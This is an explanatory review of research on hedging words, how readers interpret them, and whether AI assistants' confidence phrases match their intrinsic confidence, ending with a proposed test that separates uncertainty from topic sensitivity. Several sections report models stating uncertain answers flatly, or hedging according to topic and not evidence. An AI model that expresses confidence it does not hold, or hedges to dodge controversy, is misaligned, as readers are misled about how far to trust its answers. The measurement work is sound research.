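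This fits an earlier experiment by Kreiss, Franke and Degen (2019), in *Uncertain evidence statements and guilt perception in iterative reproductions of crime stories*, where hedges changed what readers thought the author believed but not how guilty they themselves thought the suspect was. In one sense these readers understood "allegedly" correctly, since they concluded only that the writer wasn't vouching for the accusation. But the count of hedges also included "nearly", "about" and "up to", and a phrase like "nearly three weeks later" wouldn't be expected to make a suspect look innocent. The stories being compared also differed in other ways. For both reasons, the experiment is only suggestive evidence about "allegedly".

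Readers in the same experiment did respond to the last sentence of each original story, which described the evidence. In one version the evidence overwhelmingly supported the suspects' guilt, and in the other it didn't yet justify any conclusion. With the weaker ending, readers' own ratings of guilt were about 17 points lower on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of the author's belief in the suspects' guilt were about 28 points lower. A plain sentence about the state of the evidence seems to have much of the effect that writers hope "allegedly" will have.

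### Innuendo and retelling

Older research on innuendo suggests something similar. According to Kapferer's summary, innuendo persuaded people less than direct accusation but still left a negative impression, even when the source had low credibility. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) gave participants a news story about a politician's sudden resignation. Those who also read innuendo linking the resignation to an ongoing investigation viewed the politician less favourably than a control group.

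Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, proposed that a leading question can count against someone because people assume the questioner had some basis for asking, and so treat the question itself as evidence. "Reportedly" could work in the same way, since a reader may suppose that the writer had grounds for passing on the report. This extends their idea, which concerned conversation, to writing. Hints can also be hard to correct. In experiments on news stories that misidentified the cause of a bad outcome, corrections worked less well when the story had implied the cause than when it had stated it.

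Hedges also tend to disappear as people repeat a story. In the 2019 experiment, 74 students read a crime story and rewrote it from memory, with each rewrite passed to the next student. After five retellings, the average story had shrunk from 159 words to 25. Hedges disappeared faster than the rest of the text, and their share of the words fell by roughly one percentage point with each retelling. In the original version of one story, two boys were "allegedly" responsible for wrecking beehives. By the fifth retelling, one version had dropped "allegedly" and described two children arrested for destroying a beehive and facing ten years in jail.

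Kreiss and colleagues had 4,573 other people rate how guilty the suspects in the stories seemed. Across retellings, the ratings stayed about level if the original evidence was weak and drifted downwards if it was strong. The retold stories had lost the incriminating details along with the hedges.

Wording that expresses doubt may also affect what people repeat. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues report that science communication spreads less online when it expresses uncertainty (*Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, 2024). Hong found that words like "allegedly" and "supposedly" on Twitter changed how people took up evidence in scientific controversies, but by different amounts in different communities (*A Thesis, Allegedly*, 2022). The effect was especially prominent among people discussing UFOs.

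### How likely is "likely"?

People roughly agree on how to rank "likely", "probably" and "possible", but not on what probability each one expresses. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent described the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 intelligence report had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a reader took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

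The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines the probability terms in its reports. For example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) asked members of the public in 24 countries what probabilities such statements conveyed. People typically gave answers closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Their answers were closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word.

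Even if an assistant wrote "likely" exactly when it was 75 percent sure, some readers would take it to mean 55 percent and others 90. "May" is worse, because it doesn't correspond to any particular number.

Oba and Berger, in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, tested whether the strength of a hedge affects what people do. They offered 111 participants a choice of two articles, one of which took longer to read for the same pay, and showed them a previous reader's comment recommending the longer one. When the comment was "This will be a great article", 63 percent chose the longer article. The same percentage chose it when the comment began with "I believe", but only 20 percent did when it began with "I guess". The groups had fewer than 40 people each, so the exact percentages are rough, but the 43-point gap is large.

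This result is a useful correction to studies that count all hedges together. "I believe" did not hurt the speaker here, although in the headlines "tortoise breeders believe" made a factual matter seem like opinion. The two results are compatible because whether an article will be great is largely a matter of opinion, and someone who says "I believe" in a recommendation is expressing their own conviction, while a headline writer who uses "believe" is describing someone else's.

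Personal hedges also tended to persuade people more than impersonal ones. In another experiment with 111 people, 44 percent followed the recommendation when it began "Looks like", 63 percent when it began "Looks to me like" and 68 percent when it had no hedge. The gap between the two hedged versions could be due to chance (p = .10), but a larger experiment with 400 people found the same pattern for products such as blenders and lawn mowers. "I'd argue" and "it feels to me like" were more persuasive than "arguably" and "it feels like", with average scores of 4.86 and 4.38 out of 7. Stronger hedges also scored higher than weaker ones, by a slightly larger margin (4.91 to 4.25). (The manuscript gives an effect size of .80 for the second comparison, but its test statistic implies about .08.) Oba and Berger attribute both effects to how confident the speaker seems.

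Confident wording is more persuasive when the speaker has some expertise. In a study with 527 participants, "almost certainly, this car is in good shape" was more persuasive than "it feels like this car is in good shape" when the speaker was a trusted mechanic. When the speaker knew little about cars, the two statements were equally persuasive. People who see an assistant as an expert may therefore pay more attention to its hedges than those who see it as a tool that makes things up.

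### Does hedging cost the writer trust?

A hedge could make readers doubt only the hedged statement, or it could make the writer look evasive. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. The researchers told some readers that a figure, such as a number of migrants, was uncertain. Those readers perceived the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Most of that drop came from verbal statements that there was some uncertainty, not from numerical ranges. Unlike a range, a vague verbal warning leaves readers to guess how uncertain the figure is.

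In other studies, the effect of hedging varied with who was hedging. Kreiss and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which hedges made witnesses less credible and a 2008 study in which they made journalists and scientists more trustworthy. Perhaps readers expect caution from a scientist but not from someone describing what they saw. In one series of experiments, caveats in science stories conveyed caution without noticeably lowering readers' interest, and journalism students choosing press releases in a mock newsroom didn't mark down those with caveats.

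To avoid looking biased, an assistant can attribute each side's claims without assessing them, but an experiment with 436 students suggests that this may not work. According to the American Press Institute, half of the students read a story about a protest over labour and environmental issues in which two sides disagreed about the facts. The others read the same story plus three paragraphs in which the journalist checked the competing claims and found that each side had made some that held up and some that did not.

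| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Dispute left open | Dispute settled |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased and credible | 5.23 | 5.64 |
| Satisfied a need for information | 3.80 | 4.45 |
| Would read another story on related issues | 5.56 | 5.97 |

Readers of the longer story also ended up with more accurate beliefs, whatever their politics. The ratings rose by only about half a point on an eleven-point scale. The journalist's verdict was also balanced, and the experiment can't rule out that a story finding one side wrong about everything would have looked less neutral to that side's supporters. Students with no interest in the issues, however, came away finding politics more confusing.

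Labelling some claims can also change how people read the unlabelled ones. In research on fact-checkers' warnings, which included an experiment with 5,271 people, warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them but made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Readers apparently assumed that somebody had checked those too. If hedges work the same way, an assistant that writes "reportedly" in one sentence makes the next, unhedged sentence look verified. This would help readers if the assistant hedged according to the evidence, but if it hedged according to the topic, they would become overconfident about claims on any topic it didn't hedge.

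### When the writer is an assistant

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

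This result may not conflict with Oba and Berger's finding that first-person hedges made recommendations more persuasive. The first person may make the speaker's position clearer, whether the speaker is supporting a statement ("I'd argue") or withholding support ("I'm not sure"). No experiment has tested this explanation by crossing the two kinds of phrase. If this explanation is right, "it's not clear" is a weak warning because a reader can't tell whether the assistant lacks the answer or nobody has it. "Reportedly" is at least as ambiguous, although the participants in this experiment never saw it.

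People may infer an assistant's confidence mostly from things other than hedges. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to match the model's confidence, people's estimates improved, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

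The models in that experiment included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the size of the gap is out of date. The effect of length comes from how people read, so it remains with newer models. In a long, fluent answer, the surrounding detail can draw readers' attention away from a single "may".

Readers of different languages also react differently to the same kind of hedge. In *Humans Overrely on Overconfident Language Models, Across Languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou found that participants were significantly more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. The models they tested also hedged most in Japanese. Japanese speakers may discount hedges because they see so many used for politeness. An assistant that hedges equally often in both languages could therefore leave its Japanese readers more confident in its answers than its English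 readers.

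## Do the confidence words in assistants' answers match how sure the model is?

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether "probably" reflects real uncertainty in the model. In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a way to score how well a model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence, and several later studies use a version of it.

### Scoring one answer

1. A second language model, called the judge, splits the answer into assertions, each of which could be true or false on its own.
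2. The researchers put the same question to the original model again, often 20 times, at a setting that lets its answers vary.
3. The judge counts how many of the new answers contradict each assertion. The share that don't contradict it is the model's intrinsic confidence in that assertion.
4. The judge scores the decisiveness of each assertion from 0 to 1. This is the probability that a reader would give the assertion on the basis of the wording alone.

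The answer's faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two numbers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give formulas that amount to this:

intrinsic confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ all new answers)

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose someone asks an assistant about an invented bridge, and the assistant replies, "The bridge is in Norway. Anna Berg probably designed it, and it opened in 1934."

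| Assertion | New answers that contradict it (of 20) | Intrinsic confidence | Decisiveness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is in Norway | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Anna Berg designed it ("probably") | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| It opened in 1934 | 12 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The average gap is about 0.27, so the answer scores 0.73. Most of the loss comes from the date, which the model gave without a hedge even though 12 of the 20 new answers gave a different year. If the model had written "possibly in 1934" and the judge had scored that wording at 0.4, the answer would have scored 0.93. The "probably" also lowers the score slightly, because the model was more confident about the designer than the word suggests.

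### Scoring a whole model

If researchers simply averaged faithfulness over all answers, a model that is nearly always sure could score close to 1 without ever hedging, because its few unsure answers would hardly affect the average. To avoid this, they usually use a measure called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and give every band equal weight. A perfect match between wording and confidence scores 1.

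Yona and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty models express is only weakly aligned with their intrinsic confidence. A model scores 0.5 if its wording is unrelated to its confidence, and they report that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, though they don't name the models behind that range.

Even this reading may overstate how well the hedges match the model's confidence. A model that never hedges scores 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 and its confidence, spread evenly over the bands, averages 0.5. If a model instead attaches the same "maybe", with a decisiveness of 0.5, to every answer, its wording is just as uninformative, but it scores 0.75 because the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence averages 0.25. A score of 0.7 could therefore mean that a model's hedges partly follow its confidence, or that it hedges everything a little. Researchers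 have to look at decisiveness and confidence separately to find out which.

### Missing hedges and misplaced hedges

A model can state something flatly when it is unsure, or hedge when it is sure. The score counts a gap of 0.4 the same in either direction, but the two errors cause different harm. Missing hedges lead people to trust answers they should check, while unneeded ones make good answers look doubtful and may teach people to ignore hedges.

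Assistants seem mostly to hedge too little when nobody asks them to hedge. That was the main finding of the 2024 paper, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when it compared wording with correctness. It grouped answers by how confident they sounded and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right, a measure called calibration error. On SimpleQA, a set of short, deliberately hard factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had a calibration error of 48 percentage points. The model gets only about a fifth of these questions right, so the error is presumably mostly overconfidence.

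When the researchers told GPT-5 mini to hedge if it was unsure, its error fell to 34 points, and its wording separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. This suggests that its earlier wording had left out some of its uncertainty. The same instruction helped OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b much less, lowering its error only from 66 points to 63.

The best evidence of misplaced hedges comes from reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models with versions of them given extra training on worked solutions in maths and science. The study scored the working instead of the final answer. The table shows two estimates of confidence, one based on the model's internal states and one on how strongly it favoured particular next words.

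| Model and questions | Decisiveness | Confidence (internal states) | Confidence (next words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, maths | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, science | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.82 |

(Each cell shows the score before and after the reasoning training.)

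After training, the models' written reasoning contained much more hesitation and self-correction, but neither estimate of confidence fell by more than 0.09. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution reflect how sure they were. This may be right, but both estimates depend on how predictable the next words are, and a model could be almost certain to write "wait, let me check that" while being unsure of the answer. An estimate from repeated sampling would have helped to resolve this, but the comparison didn't include one. It also provides little evidence about the final answers, which are what most people read.

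Elsewhere in the study, how faithful the same working looked depended heavily on how confidence was estimated. Decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence estimated from next words, but only 0.10 with confidence estimated by sampling the next step repeatedly. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put things in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

The two main reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, scored between 0.65 and 0.79 on a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model uses. Because the measure is different, these scores don't show that they did better than the leading models, which scored 0.5 to 0.7. A high score on the variant is easier to get when the range is narrow. For example, a model whose confidence varied only between 0.6 and 0.9 could score above 0.9 by using the same fairly confident wording every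 time.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found another sign of excessive caution. On questions with four possible answers, models sometimes expressed less than 25 percent confidence in the answer they chose. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, so confidence in the best answer should not be lower than that.

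### Does each phrase at least keep its meaning?

Decisiveness depends on how people read a phrase, so a model that used "perhaps" whenever it was 90 percent sure would get a poor faithfulness score. A regular user could still learn what "perhaps" meant in its answers, provided the meaning stayed the same across subjects.

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), Liu, Zong and colleagues measured how often a model is right when it uses a given phrase. For example, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" 31 times on one set of yes-or-no questions and was right 20 times, so the phrase corresponded to about 65 percent accuracy there. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones, on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, school maths, medicine and law.

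The values carried over quite well to new questions from the same set, with an average calibration error of 8 points. On questions from a different set, the error rose to 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points the researchers got by asking the models for a percentage. The order of the phrases also changed between sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21 and a high of 0.37, for Qwen 2.5 32B. A user who had learned how often GPT-4o is right when it says "probably" in a general quiz couldn't assume the same rate for medical questions.

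Liu and colleagues also criticize the models for almost never using a phrase whose answers were right less than 10 percent of the time. This seems unfair, because six of the seven sets gave the model two to five options. Even answers marked with a phrase that meant "I have no idea" should have been right at least 20 percent of the time by chance.

A bigger problem with using accuracy is that it doesn't measure how sure the model is. If answers with "probably" are right less often on medical questions, the model may be using the word for less certain answers, or it may be just as sure as on other questions but wrong more often. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, avoid this problem by replacing accuracy with intrinsic confidence. They define a phrase's marker internal confidence as the model's average intrinsic confidence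 in the sentences where it uses the phrase, and they treat sentences without a hedge as a separate category. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions, using seven measures of stability.

| What the measure captures | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Average error when a phrase's value is applied to new questions from the same set | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Average error when it is applied to a different set | 0.12 to 0.29 |
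| Variation in one phrase's value between sets, relative to its average | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Variation between different phrases within a set, relative to their average | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Agreement between sets on the order of the phrases | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation between a phrase's value and accuracy across sets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation between a phrase's value and cMFG across sets | −0.66 to 0.68 |

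(The last three rows are correlations, which can run from −1 to 1.)

GPT-5's phrases were off by 0.11 within a set and 0.26 between sets, so their meanings also shifted with the subject. The small variation between phrases is perhaps more worrying. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was only 0.08. If that model's phrases had an average confidence of 0.9, most of them would have been within about 0.07 of that. The models' confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1, so a lack of unsure answers didn't cause this. Larger models used each phrase more consistently but differentiated less between phrases.

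For most of these models, whether a sentence has a hedge seems to be more informative than which hedge it has, so a reader who tries to distinguish an assistant's "likely" from its "possibly" is probably reading too much into them. The correlations for the order of the phrases were 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13 models, but much of this came from the unhedged sentences. Without them, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. The latter isn't much better than the 0.21 in the study based on accuracy. Qwen3 1.7B, one of the smallest models, was an exception and stayed at 0.78.

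Liu and Cohan also compared models' intrinsic confidence when using each phrase with how certain the phrase sounds to people. The mismatch tended to be largest for phrases that went with the highest intrinsic confidence. They suggest that models use these phrases automatically, regardless of how sure they are. When a model is almost sure, its wording can't sound much more certain than it is, so a large mismatch probably means that the phrases sounded too doubtful.

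The models in these results were told to hedge. The prompt asked for a short answer with at most one hedge per sentence, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could. Assistants without such instructions may use fewer hedging phrases and use them differently.

### Choosing a word for a known probability

A model could choose the wrong hedge because it gauges its own confidence badly or because it matches words to probabilities badly. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested only the second in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, from an imaginary forecasting system. For each list, the model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. A model scored well if its phrases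 rose in step with the numbers and it used the whole range.

GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood. Its choices were within about 8 percentage points, on average, of the probabilities that experts attach to those phrases. Seven of the other models, most of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points. The results didn't consistently depend on whether the forecast was about something serious, such as cancer, or about restaurants.

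No model scored above 0.40 on the certainty of the forecast. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, though it scored 0.57 with a different measure of spread. The models mostly chose phrases like "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were, and giving them the summary statistics didn't help.

But this part of the test was rather harsh, because it penalised models that never used the strongest phrases for uncertainty, even though avoiding them may have been sensible. Even in the least certain forecasts, the standard deviation of the probabilities was only about 7 percentage points, and few people would call "45 percent, give or take 7" highly uncertain.

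The likelihood result is more useful here because it suggests that a leading model can match words like "likely" to probabilities quite well when given the probability. If the model's hedges still don't match its own confidence, a poor grasp of these words probably isn't the main reason.

### Other languages

Most of this research is in English. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of confidence in seven languages, and asked native speakers how sure each answer sounded. The phrases meant to sound most confident sounded less confident in Japanese than in the other languages, while those meant to sound least confident sounded more confident in Italian and Hindi than in English, French or German. Only seven to ten people per language gave usable ratings. The phrases also weren't translations of one another, so some of the difference may come from GPT-5 mini's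 choice of words.

The researchers then tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. They compared four measures of how sure a model was. The probabilities it assigned to the answer letters best predicted whether it was right, followed by repeated sampling, then its hedges, and last the percentages it stated. English had the lowest calibration error, though its lead over French could be due to chance. Differences in accuracy explained only part of the gap between languages.

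Asking for hedges also seemed to make the models' own answer probabilities less well calibrated. When the models had to answer with a confidence phrase after seeing a few examples, the calibration error of those probabilities was 0.28, compared with 0.11 when they gave only the answer letter.

In a smaller test without answer options, the hedges had a calibration error of 0.49, and only a quarter of the answers were right. Most of that error is almost certainly overconfidence. The average probability of the words in the answer had a larger error, 0.54, so compared with word probabilities, hedges may be more useful in ordinary conversation than in multiple-choice tests. However, these models are much weaker than the leading assistants, and the study compared hedges with correctness rather than intrinsic confidence.

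### What the measurements miss

Repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them.

A model's confidence can fall only slightly when its accuracy falls sharply. DeepSeek-R1-8B answered 63 percent of a set of olympiad maths problems correctly but only 6 percent of the questions in a very hard expert exam. Its confidence in the steps of its working, estimated by repeated sampling, fell only from 0.73 to 0.65. Similarly, a model whose training data end before a verdict may say every time that the trial is still going on, and a high faithfulness score would not reveal the error.

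Besides missing knowledge, answers can vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model is unsure whether it should answer. Yona and colleagues point out that "it depends on what you meant" and "I don't recall" are appropriate in different situations, but a single confidence number can't show which applies.

The judge is another source of error. Liu and Cohan's judge scored stock phrases close to how people did. It gave "probably" an average of 0.68, where people's median was 0.70, and both gave "we believe" 0.75. But on 800 longer texts, its scores had a correlation of only 0.68 with people's ratings, and the other judges they tried did worse. Earlier scores may be even less reliable. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a study of prompts that make hedges more faithful, found that the 2024 paper's judging method had a correlation of just 0.21 with human ratings of hedged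 short answers.

Tao and colleagues measured such errors on phrases whose strength people had rated from 0 to 100. With the 2024 method, even GPT-5 was typically off by about 17 points, while a small model trained on human ratings was off by about 7. They kept only phrases on which several raters roughly agreed, so errors on more ambiguous wording would probably be larger. Any error by the judge tends to widen the gap between decisiveness and confidence, so even a perfectly faithful model would score below 1, and some of the shortfall in published scores must come from the measurement.

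Nearly all the tests also use short factual questions with one right answer. Yona and colleagues exclude long answers and contested claims, where an assistant has most use for "reportedly" and "allegedly". A model could also do well on such tests without basing its hedges on its own confidence. Yona and colleagues warn that it might learn, for example, to hedge whenever a question mentions somebody obscure. That rule would work in a quiz about obscure people, where models are less sure, but it could fail on other questions.

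### Why "claims" has no clear score

Suppose an assistant writes "The ministry claims the plant dumped solvent in the river". The judge first has to decide what the sentence asserts. If it extracts "the ministry claims that the plant dumped solvent", the wording is fully decisive, because nothing in the sentence casts doubt on the ministry having made the claim. If it extracts "the plant dumped solvent", the measurement itself has caused attribution loss, and the judge has to score the decisiveness of something the assistant never asserted.

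The definition of decisiveness doesn't help much. Decisiveness is defined as how probable the dumping would seem to a reader who had only the wording to go on, but that depends largely on how much the reader trusts the ministry. Two readers might both understand the sentence correctly, yet one might say 0.9 and the other 0.3.

Intrinsic confidence also has two values, one for whether the ministry made the claim and one for whether the plant dumped anything. If all 20 new answers say the ministry made the claim, and 12 of them add that inspectors found no solvent, the model's confidence is 1.0 on the first point and 0.4 on the second. The assistant's sentence is perfectly faithful on the first point. On the second, there is no decisiveness to compare with the 0.4, because the assistant hasn't taken a position. "The ministry said" would produce the same numbers, so the score couldn't detect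 the extra doubt that editors hear in "claims".

"Reportedly" raises the same difficulty, and the reader also can't tell whose report it is. Liu and Cohan checked their judge on 16 phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and none was an attribution verb or an adverb like "reportedly". The published scores therefore describe an assistant's use of "probably" much better than its use of "reportedly". To cover attribution, a test would have to record the model's confidence that the source made the statement separately from its confidence that the statement is true. It would also have to score the wording against the second confidence only when the answer indicates whether the source is right.

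## What test would separate uncertainty from topic sensitivity?

An assistant that hedges more about euthanasia than about national parks could be avoiding controversy, or it could be less sure of its answers about euthanasia. Charged topics are often uncertain too. For example, people argue about a war's death toll partly because nobody has a full count.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found that chat models answered less consistently on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, though for GPT-4o the difference was only about 17 percent. Researchers treat inconsistent answers as a sign of low intrinsic confidence, so an assistant that hedged only when it was unsure might still hedge more on controversial topics. However, the study's questions concerned values, and the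 models it tested are old.

Suppose an assistant hedges 10 percent of the statements it is sure of and 30 percent of those it is unsure of, whatever the topic. If it is unsure of 20 percent of its statements on neutral topics and 60 percent on sensitive ones, it will hedge 14 percent of the neutral statements and 22 percent of the sensitive ones. The 8-point gap comes entirely from uncertainty, so a raw correlation between hedging and sensitivity is weak evidence that sensitivity itself causes hedging.

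Some tests don't separate uncertainty from topic sensitivity. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes instructions for an automated auditor that looks for overconfidence, on the assumption that a well-calibrated model hedges at least 67 percent of the time on contested topics. That is reasonable where experts disagree. But the public also disputes some claims that experts don't, and on those the auditor could mistake a correct, plain answer for overconfidence.

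### Crossing the two

A better test needs statements of all four kinds.

| | Neutral topic | Charged topic |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | The Moon causes most of the ocean tides | The MMR vaccine does not cause autism |
| Poorly supported | European eels find the Sargasso Sea mainly by smell | COVID-19 first reached people through a laboratory accident |

Subject experts should rate how well the evidence supports each statement. Other people should rate how charged each topic is, seeing only the topic ("vaccines and autism") and not the statement. If the same people rated both, someone who found a debate heated might also rate its evidence as weak. The four groups of statements should be similar in how obscure and how recent their subjects are, since a model may be less sure about obscure or recent subjects.

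The experts' ratings describe the public evidence, which the model may not have learned. The test therefore also needs the model's intrinsic confidence, which Liu and Cohan estimate sentence by sentence. If the evidence is strong but the model's confidence is low, a hedge is honest, even though a better-informed assistant wouldn't need it.

Researchers can also vary the uncertainty while keeping the topic the same. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail missing. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" But a vague question isn't the same as weak evidence, and the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the vague questions. It may be better to give the assistant invented documents,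 such as a factory inspection report that is either thorough or sketchy and concerns either mislabelled paint or child labour.

### The regression

Let "unsure" be 1 when the model is unsure of a statement and 0 when it is sure, and let "sensitive" be 1 for charged topics and 0 for neutral ones. Then:

hedge rate = a + b × unsure + c × sensitive + d × (unsure × sensitive)

Take these invented hedge rates:

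| | Neutral topic | Sensitive topic |
|---|---|---|
| Model is sure | 10% | 45% |
| Model is unsure | 30% | 50% |

They give the following coefficients.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| a | Hedge rate when the model is sure and the topic is neutral | 10 |
| b | Extra hedging when the model is unsure, on neutral topics | +20 |
| c | Extra hedging on sensitive topics when the model is sure | +35 |
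| d | Change in the effect of being unsure when the topic is sensitive | −15 |

If hedging depended only on uncertainty, b would be large and c and d would be zero. Here, uncertainty raises the hedging rate by 20 points on neutral topics but only 5 (b + d) on sensitive ones. That makes a hedge 3 times as likely on neutral topics, but only 1.1 times as likely on sensitive ones.

Suppose the model is unsure of 20 percent of its statements on both neutral and sensitive topics. Out of 100 statements on neutral topics, it hedges 6 of the 20 it is unsure of and 8 of the 80 it is sure of. The chance that it is unsure of a hedged statement is therefore 6 out of 14, or about 43 percent. Out of 100 statements on sensitive topics, it hedges 10 of the 20 and 36 of the 80, so the chance is 10 out of 46, or about 22 percent. That is barely above the original 20 percent, so a reader learns almost nothing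 from a hedge on a sensitive topic.

Most of that loss comes from c, not d. If d were zero, the model would hedge 65 percent of the sensitive statements it was unsure of, and a hedge would still raise the chance only to about 27 percent. An assistant can respond to uncertainty just as strongly on sensitive topics as on others, but the hedges it adds whether or not it is sure can make that response hard to detect.

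Sadi and colleagues' data allow a similar calculation for errors, though not for sensitivity. About 44 percent of the answers their models attempted were wrong, compared with 64 percent of hedged answers and 40 percent of unhedged ones. A hedge was therefore a somewhat useful sign of error, but its absence gave readers very little information.

Researchers usually fit a logistic version of the regression, which uses odds so that predicted rates stay between 0 and 100 percent. In the invented example, being unsure multiplies the odds of a hedge by 3.9 on neutral topics and by 1.2 on sensitive ones. The value of d depends on the scale. If the rate in the last cell were 65 percent, d would be zero in percentage points but still negative in the logistic version, where the multipliers would be 3.9 and 2.3. Researchers should therefore publish the four rates as well as the coefficients.

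Detecting the product term also takes much more data. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of −15 points at the usual 5 percent threshold, a study would need about 280 independent answers in each cell, compared with about 22 to detect a c of 35 points. A small study could therefore show that an assistant hedges more on sensitive topics, but not whether its hedges respond less to uncertainty there. Repeated answers to one question tend to be similar, so they add less information than answers to different questions. Sadi and colleagues dealt with this by giving each question and each model its own baseline in the regression.

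### What counts as a hedge

*Clash of Languages* (2026) combines opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats into one score from 1 to 5. The sentence "vaccines don't cause autism, though some parents believe they do" could therefore score as hedged, although the writer expresses no doubt. A crossed test should count the three separately.

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three small models about settled science while varying how sceptical the user sounded, and measured hedging, false balance and plain assertion of the consensus separately. Llama 3.1 8B's combined score on climate questions changed because the model asserted the consensus more, while its hedging stayed about the same.

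The strength of a hedge matters too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes doctors who tell a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Counting hedged sentences would not reveal this difference, because "possibly" and "probably" are both hedges.

Whoever scores the strength of the wording shouldn't see the topic. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or doubtful?*, found that people think a "possible" medical condition is more probable when it is more severe, because they take the word as politeness. A scorer who could see the topic might therefore rate the same "possibly" as more certain for deafness than for insomnia. Replacing the topic with a neutral placeholder would avoid this.

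### The nearest studies

No published study appears to have run the full crossed design on AI assistants' ordinary answers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues came closest by varying the topics of their forecasts, but they note that their six settings, from floods (high stakes) to hikes to see the aurora (low stakes), were too unbalanced for a proper test. A high-stakes topic such as flooding is also not necessarily controversial, and the models had to pick phrases from a list.

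Research on people suggests that the list matters. In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) told 132 people that a friend's shares had a 50 percent chance of losing value, and asked them to pick one of seven phrases to tell the friend so. Of those who said they just wanted to convey the probability, 6 percent chose a phrase that meant less than 50 percent, compared with 26 percent of those who wanted to be tactful and 47 percent of the 17 who wanted to avoid blame.

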